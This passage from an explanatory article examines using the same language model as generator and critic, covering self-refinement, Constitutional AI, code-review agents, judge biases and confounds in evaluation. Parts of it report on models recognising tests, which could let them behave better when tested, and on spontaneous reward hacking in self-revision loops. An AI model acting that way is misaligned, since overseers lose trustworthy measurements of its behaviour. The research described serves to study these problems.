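# Using the same AI model as generator and critic: what it controls for and what it hides

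## Generators, critics and degrees of sameness

A large language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt. Researchers and software developers often use one model call to write an answer, an essay or some code, and another to check the result. The first call is the generator and the second is the critic. Both can run on the same trained model. Some researchers choose this arrangement because it keeps differences between models out of their comparisons. Others avoid it because a model may overlook its own mistakes.

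A model that fills both the generator and critic roles can contradict itself. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from September 2023, in which ChatGPT correctly answered "what is 7+8" with 15 but called the statement "7+8=15" false. Across tasks ranging from arithmetic to changing the style of a sentence, GPT-4's verdicts as critic were consistent with its outputs as generator about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A second call to the same model can therefore bring out something the first did not, though in the 7+8 example it brought out a new error.

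### What a critic returns

Some critics write critiques in prose that point out faults and usually propose repairs, but someone still has to decide what to do about them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a service that reviews pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) in this way. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the service comments on the relevant lines and neither approves nor blocks the change.

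A judge gives a rating. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes judges that score one output at a time, pick the better of two, or work through a checklist of criteria. Writing the criteria can take more work than applying them. When an engineer at Anthropic paired a generator agent with an evaluator agent for long coding jobs, the engineer had to write down criteria for matters of taste before the evaluator could grade reliably.

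A verifier accepts or rejects a result. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can set a goal, and a separate evaluator checks after every turn whether the agent has met it. According to Anthropic, the agent keeps working until the goal resolves. A wrong verdict does more harm here than a poor comment, because wrongly accepting a result ends the work.

Many systems mix these forms. A written critique may end with a score, and the program around the model may accept the output if the score is high enough. A test suite or a compiler is not a critic in the sense used here, because it produces its result without calling a model.

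### The loop of draft, critique and revision

The best-known same-model loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. It needs one model and three prompts, and no extra training:

1. The model receives a generation prompt and the task, and writes a draft.
2. The same model receives a feedback prompt, the task and the draft, and writes a critique. Worked examples in the prompt steer it towards feedback that names a specific passage and a concrete change.
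3. The same model receives a revision prompt, the task and all drafts and critiques so far, and writes a new draft.

The second and third steps repeat until the critique indicates that no more changes are needed or the loop reaches its limit, which was four rounds in the experiments. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to add up the numbers from 1 to N. The first draft adds them one by one. The critique describes this as slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which the revision uses.

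Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models, and the gains varied widely. With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent, but the share of school mathematics problems it answered correctly rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. They also read through 35 cases in which the loop had failed to improve a draft. In these cases the critic was usually at fault. The critique proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 percent of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent. The reviser misapplied good advice in the remaining 6 percent.

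A few months earlier, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had used a similar loop at Anthropic for a different purpose, to produce training data for a harmless assistant. They started with a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. When they asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model named an app. They then asked it, in the same conversation, to identify what was harmful in its last response. It replied that breaking into the wifi was an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. Finally, they asked it to rewrite the response, and the new version advised against the break-in.

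Each pair of instructions expressed one of 16 written principles, which the program drew at random. Each request went through four rounds, and the researchers then trained a model on the revised answers. They read samples and judged that the first revision removed most of the harm, even though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. They also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Including the critique improved harmlessness scores for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones.

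That result seems at odds with *Self-Refine*, where the critique could be indispensable. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT revise without feedback, its score fell from 43.2 to 0 at reversing a text's sentiment, but only from 27.5 to 24.8 at speeding up code. Perhaps a critique matters most when the instruction to revise doesn't already specify what to change, as "Remove any harmful content" largely does.

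### Coding agents that review code

The same loop is now used in everyday software work. Coding agents, which are models that can read and edit files and run programs, produce more code than people can read closely, and their developers have added automatic reviewers.

OpenAI's agent Codex both writes and reviews code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) states that the writer and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, although reviewing was a separate part of its training. Programmers can call the reviewer with a command before they share their code, and within OpenAI it reviews every pull request. It commented on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of the comments on human-written pull requests.

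Claude Code also has a review command. By default it starts a subagent, a helper with its own conversation, which returns its findings to the programmer's session. Until version 2.1.218, the command ran inside that session. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company runs a team of review agents on nearly all of its own pull requests.

GitHub instead uses different models for the two roles. Users of its Copilot command-line agent choose the model that does the work, and the built-in critic, Rubber Duck, runs on a different one. In the first release, GPT-5.4 reviewed the plans and code of Claude models. GitHub argued at the launch that a model reviewing its own work remains bound by "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for GPT sessions in May. According to *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code*,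 OpenAI's plug-in for Claude Code, a competitor's product, lets users ask Codex for a standard review or a more sceptical one.

### Four degrees of sameness

Developers call nearly all of these reviewers independent. Anthropic uses the word for a Claude subagent that is given the changed lines and the review criteria but not the reasoning behind the change. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* uses it for a model from another company. These are different kinds of separation, and it helps to distinguish four degrees.

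| Degree | Trained model | What the critic sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | the same | the output and the exchange that led to it | critique stage of Bai and colleagues |
| Same model, fresh context | the same | the output, usually with the task or criteria | feedback step of Madaan and colleagues |
| Same family | a relative from the same developer | depends on the setup | preference stage of Bai and colleagues |
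| Different developer | an unrelated line of models | depends on the setup | Rubber Duck, from GitHub |

In the first degree of sameness, the critic continues the same conversation in which it generated the work. Course slides from UT Austin give a typical prompt: "Review the change you just made. Did you miss anything?" The slides contrast this with a command that saves the changed lines to a file and passes them to a new conversation, where the model has no record of having written the code.

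*Self-Refine* belongs to the second degree, although the whole procedure looks like one long exchange. In the paper's algorithm, the feedback call receives only the task and the latest draft, while the revising call also receives the history of earlier rounds. *Constitutional AI* instead requests the critique right after the answer, in the same conversation. The two loops therefore differ in whether the critique takes place in the conversation that produced the answer, which is also what Anthropic later changed in its review command.

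A family is a developer's line of models that share much of their data and training. For example, in the second stage of *Constitutional AI*, the fine-tuned assistant wrote two answers to each request, and a separate feedback model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. The feedback model was usually a pretrained model, which had learned from raw text but had not gone through the assistant's further training. The generator and critic were therefore different models with a common background. A large and a small model from the same developer's current range also count as a same-family pair.

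The developer's name is a convenient but rough label for the fourth degree, because two companies may train on much the same public text, and one company may train its model on the outputs of another's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) groups models by family and compares three cases: models that check their own solutions, 24 pairs within a family, and 108 pairs across families.

The table combines two variables. Moving from the first row to the second changes what the critic sees, and moving further down changes which model acts as critic. The two can vary separately, since a developer can give a complete Claude conversation to a GPT critic. A team that replaces "check your work" in the same conversation with a review by another company's model in a fresh one has changed both. If the new reviewer catches more bugs, the team does not know which change caused the improvement.

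### Two questions for the same setup

People build generator–critic setups to answer two questions, and the questions make different demands on the critic.

One kind of question is comparative, such as whether one prompt gives better outputs than another, or whether a short rule set works better than a long one. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in their constitution and found no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were. Madaan and colleagues replaced specific feedback with generic advice such as "improve the efficiency of the code", and scores dropped on all three tasks they tried.

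The main danger for such comparisons is a confound, something that varies along with the factor under study and could explain the result instead. For instance, a loop with feedback produces several drafts where a single attempt produces one, so any improvement might come from the extra tries and not from the feedback. To test this, Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT write four drafts without feedback and compared the refined output with all four. Human raters still preferred the refined one.

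The other question is how many errors remain in the outputs. A programmer about to release code wants to know whether it works, and prompt A can beat prompt B even if both produce code with a security hole. Answering this question requires ground truth, which is correctness established without the critic, by tests, answer keys or human labels. For the function that adds the numbers from 1 to N, running it with N = 4 and checking that it returns 10 provides a small piece of ground truth. Agreement between generator and critic does not provide any. Li and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "correct" would agree with itself perfectly. To address this, they randomly asked the generator for right or wrong answers, or shuffled the options before the critic chose between them.

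Product statistics often don't fully answer either question. When a programmer changes the code after a Codex comment, that is decent evidence that the comment was useful, but not evidence about the bugs Codex missed. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

The most direct measure of missed bugs is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the critic accepts. If a model gets 40 of 200 questions wrong and the critic accepts 10 of those 40 answers, the critic's false acceptance rate is 25 percent. Because the rate excludes the 160 right answers, it can be high even when the critic agrees with the answer key on most questions.

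In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT solved 74.8 percent of the mathematics problems at the first attempt, so about 25 in every 100 answers were wrong. Yet its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of answers. If both figures describe the same first drafts, the critic objected to at most 6 answers in 100. Even if all 6 were wrong, it accepted about 19 of the 25 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of at least 76 percent. When the model received outside information on whether its current answer was wrong, the loop's gain on these problems rose from almost nothing to more than 5 percentage points.

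## What using one model holds constant

Suppose a team wants to know whether a short list of writing rules produces better essays than a long one. It gives each list to the same model, collects the essays and needs something to score them. Many researchers would give that job to the model that wrote the essays. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The team wants to measure the effect of the rules and nothing else.
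2. A second model would bring its own ability, its own taste in prose and its own way of responding to prompts.
3. Using one model in both roles keeps these differences out of the experiment.
4. Whatever difference remains between the two sets of scores is therefore due to the rules.

### What a second model brings with it

Models can interpret the same evidence differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether conversation transcripts came from tests or from real use. One transcript included a request for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and a note that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the note as a decisive sign of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the transcript as practical work, reasoning that real workflows also include review criteria. If a researcher switched between these judges halfway through an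 experiment, the verdicts would change for reasons unrelated to the transcripts.

How well a question's wording works also depends on the judge model. An earlier benchmark chose five questions that worked well with GPT-4.1 and used them with every model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues assembled 20 questions and searched for the best set of up to five for each of six judges. No question appeared in all six sets. The most common one appeared in five, but it did no better than chance with GPT-5.4. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. The earlier benchmark's questions had an AUROC up to 0.08 lower than the tailored sets.

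This is a good reason to keep the same critic throughout a comparison. It also limits what the team can conclude from a single model. If a question that works for Claude fails with GPT-5.4, a rule that improves GPT-5.4's essays may do nothing for Claude's. To recommend its rules for models in general, the team has to repeat the experiment with several models.

### A constant critic can be an outsider

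Using one model as generator and critic does not keep the critic's peculiarities out of the scores, since every model has preferences in prose. The comparison is protected because the same preferences apply to both sets of essays. A critic from another company would provide the same protection if it scored all of them.

Constancy means that the same critic model, with the same prompt and settings, scores every condition in the experiment. Sameness means that one trained model is both generator and critic. The argument for using one model shows that the team needs constancy, but not that it needs sameness.

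Two studies from 2026 used opposite designs to compare versions of a system for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and a model answers from them. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested hundreds of configurations, using GPT-5.1 both to write the answers and to judge how well the documents supported them. They knew that a model may favour its own text, but they reasoned that because GPT-5.1 had written both of the answers being compared, "self-preference does not favor either candidate".

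*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) compares five versions of a question-answering system at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and Claude models judged them. The team used different model families for the two roles "to avoid confounding answer quality with self-preference".

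The two designs are equally sound in principle for finding the best version, because in each design one generator writes for every version and the assignment of judges never changes. If GPT-5.1 gives all its own answers the same bonus, the bonus cannot change which version wins, though the next section explains why it may differ between versions. Separating the families helps more when the scores themselves matter, not just their order. Sainju and colleagues report that answers from their full system contained 70.3 percent of the essential facts. A lenient GPT judge could have inflated that figure without changing the order of the five versions.

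Levy and colleagues similarly base their headline claims on rankings, because the ranking of their main system designs stayed the same under a second judge but the absolute scores did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rescored 80 answers that GPT-5.1 had already scored. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 0.879 and Claude's 0.860, and the two scores were within 0.1 of each other for two thirds of the answers, but the rank correlation was only 0.42. GPT-5.1's slightly higher average could come from self-preference or from general leniency. The data cannot distinguish the two, because GPT-5.1 wrote all the answers.

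Keeping model families apart is also hard in practice. At the Advanced Photon Source, GPT-5.4 helped write the benchmark's questions and reference answers from the facility's records. Inside the system, a small Claude model checked drafts and could trigger a rewrite. The Claude judges were therefore comparing text that another Claude model may have shaped with references that came partly from the generator's family. A Gemini model later rescored the full system's answers and largely agreed with Claude, with a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This makes a large distortion in the full system's score less likely, but the check didn't cover the other four versions.

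A single judge from outside the model families being compared can still be useful when its own family appears elsewhere in the study. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used a Claude Opus model to judge plans for multi-step tasks, and one of the four generators was also an Opus model. But the main comparison was between two systems built on GPT models, which scored 80.6 and 79.8 percent, so any bias the judge had toward Opus text would not have favored either one.

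The critic can change partway through a comparison whether or not it is the same model as the generator. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), a study of how groups of agents organise themselves, kept the judge separate from the agents but changed it from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 between two series of experiments. Scores within a series are comparable, but the paper warns against comparing absolute scores across the two. When models grade their own work, it is easy to change the critic by accident. If Claude grades Claude's essays and GPT grades GPT's, the two sets of scores come from different critics.

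| | One critic for every condition | Critic changes between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic are the same model | GPT-5.1 writes and judges for every configuration (Levy and colleagues) | Claude and GPT each grade their own essays |
| Generator and critic are different models | Claude judges GPT-5.4's answers from five systems (Sainju and colleagues) | GPT-4o judges one series and GPT-5.4 the next (*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*) |

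### What else changes with the prompt

Even a constant critic may respond to the wrong feature of an output, because a new prompt can change several features at once.

Levy and colleagues kept the documents, the generator and the judge constant across 50 questions and varied only the instruction about length. Answers averaged 40 tokens (word pieces) with the prompt for one short sentence and 249 with the prompt for detail. The judge's score for how well the documents supported the answers was 0.823 for the short answers and 0.644 for the detailed ones. Asking for detail seems to make the model invent things.

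However, a longer answer contains more claims, so the judge has more chances to find an unsupported one. After a statistical adjustment for length, the order reversed, with the short answers scoring 0.714 and the detailed ones 0.824. The instruction caused the difference in the raw scores, as the argument for using one model predicts. But a team that used those scores to measure how much the model invented would have chosen the wrong prompt, and using the same model throughout would not have revealed the mistake.

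### How Constitutional AI compared its principles

In *Constitutional AI*, one model wrote, criticised and revised the answers, but a separate preference model scored them. Bai and colleagues had trained the preference model on human choices between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. They used its scores to find that the number of principles made no significant difference to harmlessness, so that finding is not a precedent for having a model judge the effect of its own rules.

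The preference model came from the same laboratory as the generator, so the two were not fully independent. But the preference model stayed the same for every number of principles, and its standard of harmlessness came from people. It could still miss an effect it was not trained to detect. Bai and colleagues expected more principles to make the revised answers more varied, which would help in later training, but they did not measure this effect.

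Crowdworkers compared the finished models by holding conversations in which they repeatedly chose between replies from two models, making 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) used the same procedure for models trained under different principles. It found that one model, without any explicit training on harmlessness, was nearly as harmless as the model it was compared with. In both papers, models applied the principles, and people, or a model trained on their choices, measured the results.

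### Isolating the critic

Some studies test the critic itself, so the critic is the one thing they have to vary. The critique may not be why the final draft is better, since a second attempt can help by itself.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) varied only the critic's feedback in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote first drafts for a writing benchmark, and these scored 72.33 on average. The same model then revised the same drafts under the same revision prompt and settings, and the same evaluator scored the results.

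| Feedback given to the reviser | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different text | 0.55 |
| Comments from a much larger, general-purpose model | 1.49 |
| The trained critic's comments on this text | 2.78 |

About a third of the trained critic's gain would have appeared with no critique. The large model's comments improved results by only about half a point over no critique. The mismatched comments are a good control because they have the same source and form as the useful ones, so their failure shows that the content mattered.

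In another analysis, Kim and colleagues varied one role at a time. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the draft and the reviser, a judge rated the new critiques more highly, but on average the revisions hardly improved. When they kept the draft and the critique and replaced the reviser with a larger model, the revisions followed the advice more closely and improved more. If they had used a larger model in both roles, they could easily have attributed gains to its feedback that came from its skill at revising. A same-model setup has this problem whenever an experimenter upgrades the model, because both roles change together.

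### When the match is part of the question

For some questions a fixed outsider will not do. One is whether a model can improve its own answers without help. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found that many papers had run together three different questions:

- Can a model correct its own best answers by itself?
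- Can it do so with outside information, such as search results or the output of a program?
- Are the final answers better than those from other methods?

If a strong model finds the errors in a weak model's answers, the answers may improve only because the critique supplies the strong model's knowledge. Kamoi and colleagues classify feedback from stronger models as "oracle" information, alongside answer keys. They accept cross-model setups for comparing final answers with those from other methods, but not for testing whether a model can improve its own answers.

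The survey's standards require more than using a single model. The first answer must also be the best the model can give with the information available to the critic. Suppose a model answers from memory and then uses a search engine to correct itself. It could have searched before answering, so the gain may only make up for not having done so. The survey marks *Self-Refine* as having used weak prompts for some of its first drafts, so part of the improvement in those cases may come from better instructions. By these standards, the survey found no reliable evidence at the time that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks.

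Training offers another reason to match generator and critic. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same Qwen3-8B starting point, each with a different model revising in response to its comments. They then used each critic to produce training examples for Qwen3-8B. Examples from the critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained with Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. All three critics started from the same model, so the advantage must have come from the model each was trained with, not from a shared origin. A critic from another family could also gain this advantage if it were trained with the generator.

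For a related reason, Bai and colleagues started their final assistant from the same model that had written the pairs of answers used to train their preference model. They suspected that this would work better because the preference model would learn from the kind of text it would later score. That is plausible, but they report no test of it.

### A judge that matches one side

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) set up debates in which one model proposed an answer, a second opposed it and a third judged the exchange. They mostly tested this on sentences that are easy to mistranslate. To study the judge, they counted which side it chose in 200 debates for each combination of models.

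Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge debates between a GPT-4 debater and a GPT-3.5 debater. GPT-4 won 136 to 52 when arguing the opposing side and 120 to 77 when arguing the proposing side, and the remaining debates were ties. They concluded that the judge favors the side built on its own model.

The counts alone don't establish that, because GPT-4 was the stronger model and may have produced better translations. If GPT-3.5 had judged the same mixed debates and also favoured GPT-4, quality would be the likelier explanation, but the comparison includes no mixed debates with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

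Liang and colleagues sensibly recommend using one model in all the roles, or giving the judge a different model from the debaters. Either arrangement avoids a judge that shares its model with only one side. The judge may still be partial in other ways. With GPT-4 in all three roles, the judge chose the opposing side 124 times and the proposing side 67 times. Liang and colleagues think the opposing side often deserved to win because it was correcting mistakes, but a judge that tended to side with objections would produce the same pattern.

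### Six generators and six judges

*EvalDetectBench* goes further and recommends matching generator and judge even where the judge shows little sign of favouring its own family. It studies evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety test results are hard to trust.

The benchmark gives a judge transcripts from both tests and real use. For each transcript it computes P(eval), the share of questions to which the judge answers "test". The test transcripts mostly contain the judge's own work, because Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues run the tests afresh with each model where they can. Real-use transcripts are harder to obtain and usually come from public collections of replies by various models. The two groups may therefore differ in which models wrote them as well as in whether they came from tests, so a judge could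 appear to recognise tests when it is partly responding to another model's style.

To see how much it matters which model wrote a transcript, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six judges classify real-use transcripts from six models, with about 50 transcripts for each pairing. Every transcript was real use, so a perfect judge would have scored them all 0. Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts looked most like real use to every judge. They averaged 0.410 with the Claude judge, 0.527 with GPT judges and 0.603 with Gemini judges. Overall, they scored 0.155 lower than the other generators' transcripts.

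The analysis treats each score as a sum:

P(eval) = overall average + generator effect + judge effect + pairing effect + remainder

The pairing effect is the variation specific to a particular judge scoring a particular generator, after accounting for the judge's overall scoring tendency and the generator's overall scores. The judge accounted for 27.08 percent of the variation in scores, the generator for 11.25 percent and the pairing for 3.21 percent. The remaining 58.47 percent was between individual transcripts within the pairings. Any special treatment a judge gives its own model's transcripts is part of the 3.21 percent, so it accounted for much less of the variation than the ordinary differences between judges or between generators.

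The family averages show the same pattern. Judges gave transcripts from their own family an average of 0.498 and other transcripts 0.521, a gap of only 0.023. These raw averages may understate the effect. In a related experiment, the six generators were one Claude, two GPT and three Gemini models. If the same six also served as the judges, 9 of the 14 same-family pairings were Gemini with Gemini, and Gemini judges gave high scores, at least to Opus. Most of the low-scoring Opus transcripts would have been in the cross-family group. Both imbalances would narrow the gap.

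The result is also about classification, not quality, so it cannot settle whether judges overrate text from related models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable tendency for models to score their own text higher in the matrices it examined, but it cites other crossed experiments that found family effects of 3 to 12 points.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues then asked whether the generator effect came from the models' style or from the tasks their users had set. They cut each conversation down to the user's first message. In one version the judge also saw the original model's reply, and in the other it wrote its own reply and classified that. Style was evidently the larger influence, because the generator's share of the variation fell from 2.8 to 1.0 percent without the original replies. The ranking also reversed. Opus's conversations looked most like real use when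 its replies were included, but its users' tasks alone looked most like tests.

They advise researchers to take real-use transcripts from the judge's own family, or from a family whose transcripts receive similar scores. The pairing effect was small, so the main benefit of this advice is probably that it holds authorship constant. If the judge's own family wrote both the test transcripts and the real ones, authorship no longer helps to tell them apart. Having one outside generator write both groups could also achieve this, but the benchmark would then measure how well a model recognises tests of some other model, when the aim is to learn whether it recognises tests of itself.

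Matching is not always possible, since an unreleased model has no real users. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tried having the judge rewrite the last few messages of other models' conversations, but even with nine messages replaced, the generator accounted for about 10 percent of the variation. A statistical correction worked better. It adjusts each generator family's scores slightly towards those of the judge's own family, and it raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, bringing it closer to the results with matched transcripts.

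*EvalDetectBench* thus recommends matching generator and judge, because the writer's style may otherwise differ between the two groups of transcripts. Sainju and colleagues separate them, because a judge may favor its own family and raise a score that is supposed to reflect quality. Which of these confounds is the greater danger depends on the comparison the study will make.

### Exchanging one role at a time

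An experimenter can test whether using the same model in both roles matters by changing the model in each role separately. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), which compares scientific reviews by people and by models, used Gemma3-27B both to write reviews and to label the points they raised. The stated reasons were that the model had done well in academic evaluation and could run reproducibly on the university's own computers, which also kept the papers and reviews away from outside services. The study then added Qwen3-32B and ran all four combinations of writer and labeller. Comparing them can show whether a finding depends on the writer, the labeller or both, which the Gemma–Gemma results alone could not.

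Ground truth also helps. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well judges assess agents' use of software tools, comparing their scores with correct ones computed by a program. GPT-5.4 served as both a generator and a judge. It scored its own outputs 0.012 too high on average, within the range of its errors for four other generators, from 0.024 too low to 0.034 too high. An unrelated judge did not treat GPT-5.4's outputs unusually either. *AgentJudgeBench* found no overall self-preference but could not rule out an effect on one measure, sequence accuracy. It notes that isolating the cause there would require removing GPT-5.4 from one role at a time.

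## When a judge's bias cancels out of a comparison

When a team compares two lists of writing rules, a bonus that the judge gives to every essay alike cannot change which list wins. Only bias that changes with the rules can distort the comparison. To see where such bias enters, it helps to write a score as a sum:

score = quality + leniency + match effect + prompt-dependent match effect + noise

Quality is what the team wants to measure. Leniency is how generously the judge scores text from any model. The match effect is how much the score rises or falls because the generator and judge are the same model, beyond what each contributes alone. Part of this effect may vary by prompt, so that part has its own term. Noise is chance variation between outputs and between verdicts.

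Take two prompts, A and B, with the same generator and the same judge, and write d for the prompt-dependent match effect. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

score(A) − score(B) = quality(A) − quality(B) + d(A) − d(B) + noise

Leniency and the constant part of the match effect add the same amount to both scores, so they cancel out when the scores are compared. Averaging over more essays reduces the noise, but neither step removes d.

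Suppose the essays deserve 7.0 out of 10 with A and 6.8 with B, and the judge adds 0.5 for leniency and 0.4 for the constant match effect. The team sees 7.9 and 7.7. Both scores are 0.9 too high, but the difference of 0.2 is right. Now suppose B also leads the model to write in a style that it rates 0.3 higher as judge. B then scores 8.0 and wins, and scoring a thousand more essays would only make the team more confident in this wrong result.

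### An example in which the order reverses

A bias can also cancel out when the critic accepts or rejects answers instead of scoring them. In that case, the bias is in how many of the wrong answers the critic catches.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 20% | 25% |
| Share of wrong answers the critic catches | 60% | 40% |
| Errors the critic reports, as a share of all answers | 12% | 10% |
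| Errors the critic misses, as a share of all answers | 8% | 15% |

B looks 2 points better than A but is actually 5 points worse. If the team chooses B, generates 200 answers and corrects every error the critic reports, 30 wrong answers remain, compared with 16 for A. The critic catches 40 percent of B's errors in this example, but B would look better than A at any catch rate below 48 percent.

If the catch rate were the same for both prompts, the order would be right. This holds even for a critic that sometimes rejects right answers. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers the critic rejects, and f the share of right answers it rejects by mistake. Then:

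share rejected = e × c + (1 − e) × f = f + e × (c − f)

If c and f are the same for both prompts, their rejection rates differ by (e(A) − e(B)) × (c − f). The critic therefore ranks the prompts correctly as long as it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, but the measured difference is smaller than the true one. For example, a critic with c at 60 percent and f at 5 percent rejects 16 percent of A's answers and 18.75 percent of B's, a gap of 2.75 points when the true gap in error rates is 5.

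### Why a prompt can change what the critic catches

A judge catches some kinds of error better than others, and a new prompt can change which kinds the generator makes. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers to 2,092 questions. One answer in each pair was correct, and GPT-4o had planted a single error in the other. When the error was an invented fact, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the correct answer 97 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 67 percent. When the error was leaving out an essential condition, such as a reason not to give a drug, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the correct answer 86 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 95 percent.

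A prompt that asks for shorter answers could well produce fewer inventions and more omissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then catch a smaller share of the errors, and GPT-4o-mini would catch a larger share. The two judges could disagree about whether the prompt helped even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

Length has a similar effect. Li, Liu and colleagues padded the flawed answers to about twice their length and counted how often a judge picked the correct answer both before and after the padding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 92.9 percent of the pairs and GPT-4o-mini for 51.0 percent. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) found that judges can even have opposite length biases. In their system, *CoEval*, a pool of models writes test questions, answers them and scores the answers. GPT-3.5 tended to give longer responses lower scores (a correlation of −0.18), while the small model SmolLM2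 tended to give them higher ones (+0.23). Both scored the same benchmark's responses, so differences in quality are unlikely to explain the opposite signs. A prompt that asks for thoroughness would probably do worse with GPT-3.5 as judge than with SmolLM2.

How well a judge does also depends on which model planted the errors. Li, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 plant new errors in 200 of their items, using the same instructions. GPT-4o rated the new errors about as subtle as the original ones, yet every judge did worse on Claude's, by 17.8 points on average. The drops ranged from 3 to 40 points, depending on the judge and the kind of error. The judges' ranking mostly held, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 1.00 (1 means the same order) for every kind of error except omissions, where the correlation was 0.25. This helps someone choose a judge, but it doesn't show whether that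 judge will put two prompts in the right order.

An outside judge can also react to a change of prompt in any of these ways. Using the same model as generator and judge can add another bias. Suppose the long list of writing rules forbids the model's favourite phrases, and the model rewards those phrases when it judges. The long list then removes part of the match effect, so essays written with it look worse than they are.

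### Choosing and revising outputs by the critic's score

A prompt-dependent match effect becomes likely when the critic helps produce the outputs it later scores. Suppose the model writes four drafts with prompt A, and the team keeps the one its critic scores highest. A draft can win because it is good or because the critic overrates it. If quality and the critic's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winner's lead over the other drafts comes from higher quality and half from the critic's error.

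Suppose draft quality and the critic's error each have a standard deviation of half a point. If the critic picks the best of four drafts from prompt A, its pick scores on average about 0.73 points above A's typical draft but is only about 0.36 points better. Suppose also that prompt B produces a single draft that is on average 0.5 points better than A's typical draft. If the same critic scores the final outputs and gives A's draft the same score as before, A appears to win by 0.23 points when it is actually 0.14 points worse.

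Revision can further widen the gap between score and quality, because the reviser reads the critique and can supply whatever the critic rewards. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score should measure. Researchers usually study it in training, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can happen within a few rounds of revision, without any training.

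The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model played both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge wrote feedback and gave scores from 1 to 10, and the author revised the essay. Both had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. Three human readers then scored each version with that rubric, and no reader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

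GPT-3.5 and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. After the edits, GPT-3.5's scores were much higher than the readers', and in the last round the readers' scores fell while GPT-3.5's levelled off. GPT-3.5's bias was therefore much larger for the edited essays than for the originals, so subtracting one score from the other cannot remove it. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the readers' scores either stopped improving after the first round or fell in the last few.

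Another part of the experiment suggests that the shared model does not fully explain the gap between the judge's scores and the readers'. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, the same model that wrote the essays, score each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback, and its scores stayed close to the readers'. The gap depended on the history that author and judge shared. It appeared when both saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with 23 essays in each setting, that does not show the gap was zero.

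Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. They could not test this because their experiment had no condition with different models. They also found less inflation with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and both models are old, so the effect may differ in size with current ones. The reasoning about selection does not depend on which model is used, so a team still has good reason to leave the final scoring to a judge that took no part in choosing or revising the outputs, as Bai and colleagues did in *Constitutional AI* with their separate preference model.

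### Scoring both prompts with two judges

A second judge can reveal whether the first one reacts to the change of prompt. The team generates outputs from both prompts with one model. Then the generator's own model and an outside model both score every output, and the team compares the two changes:

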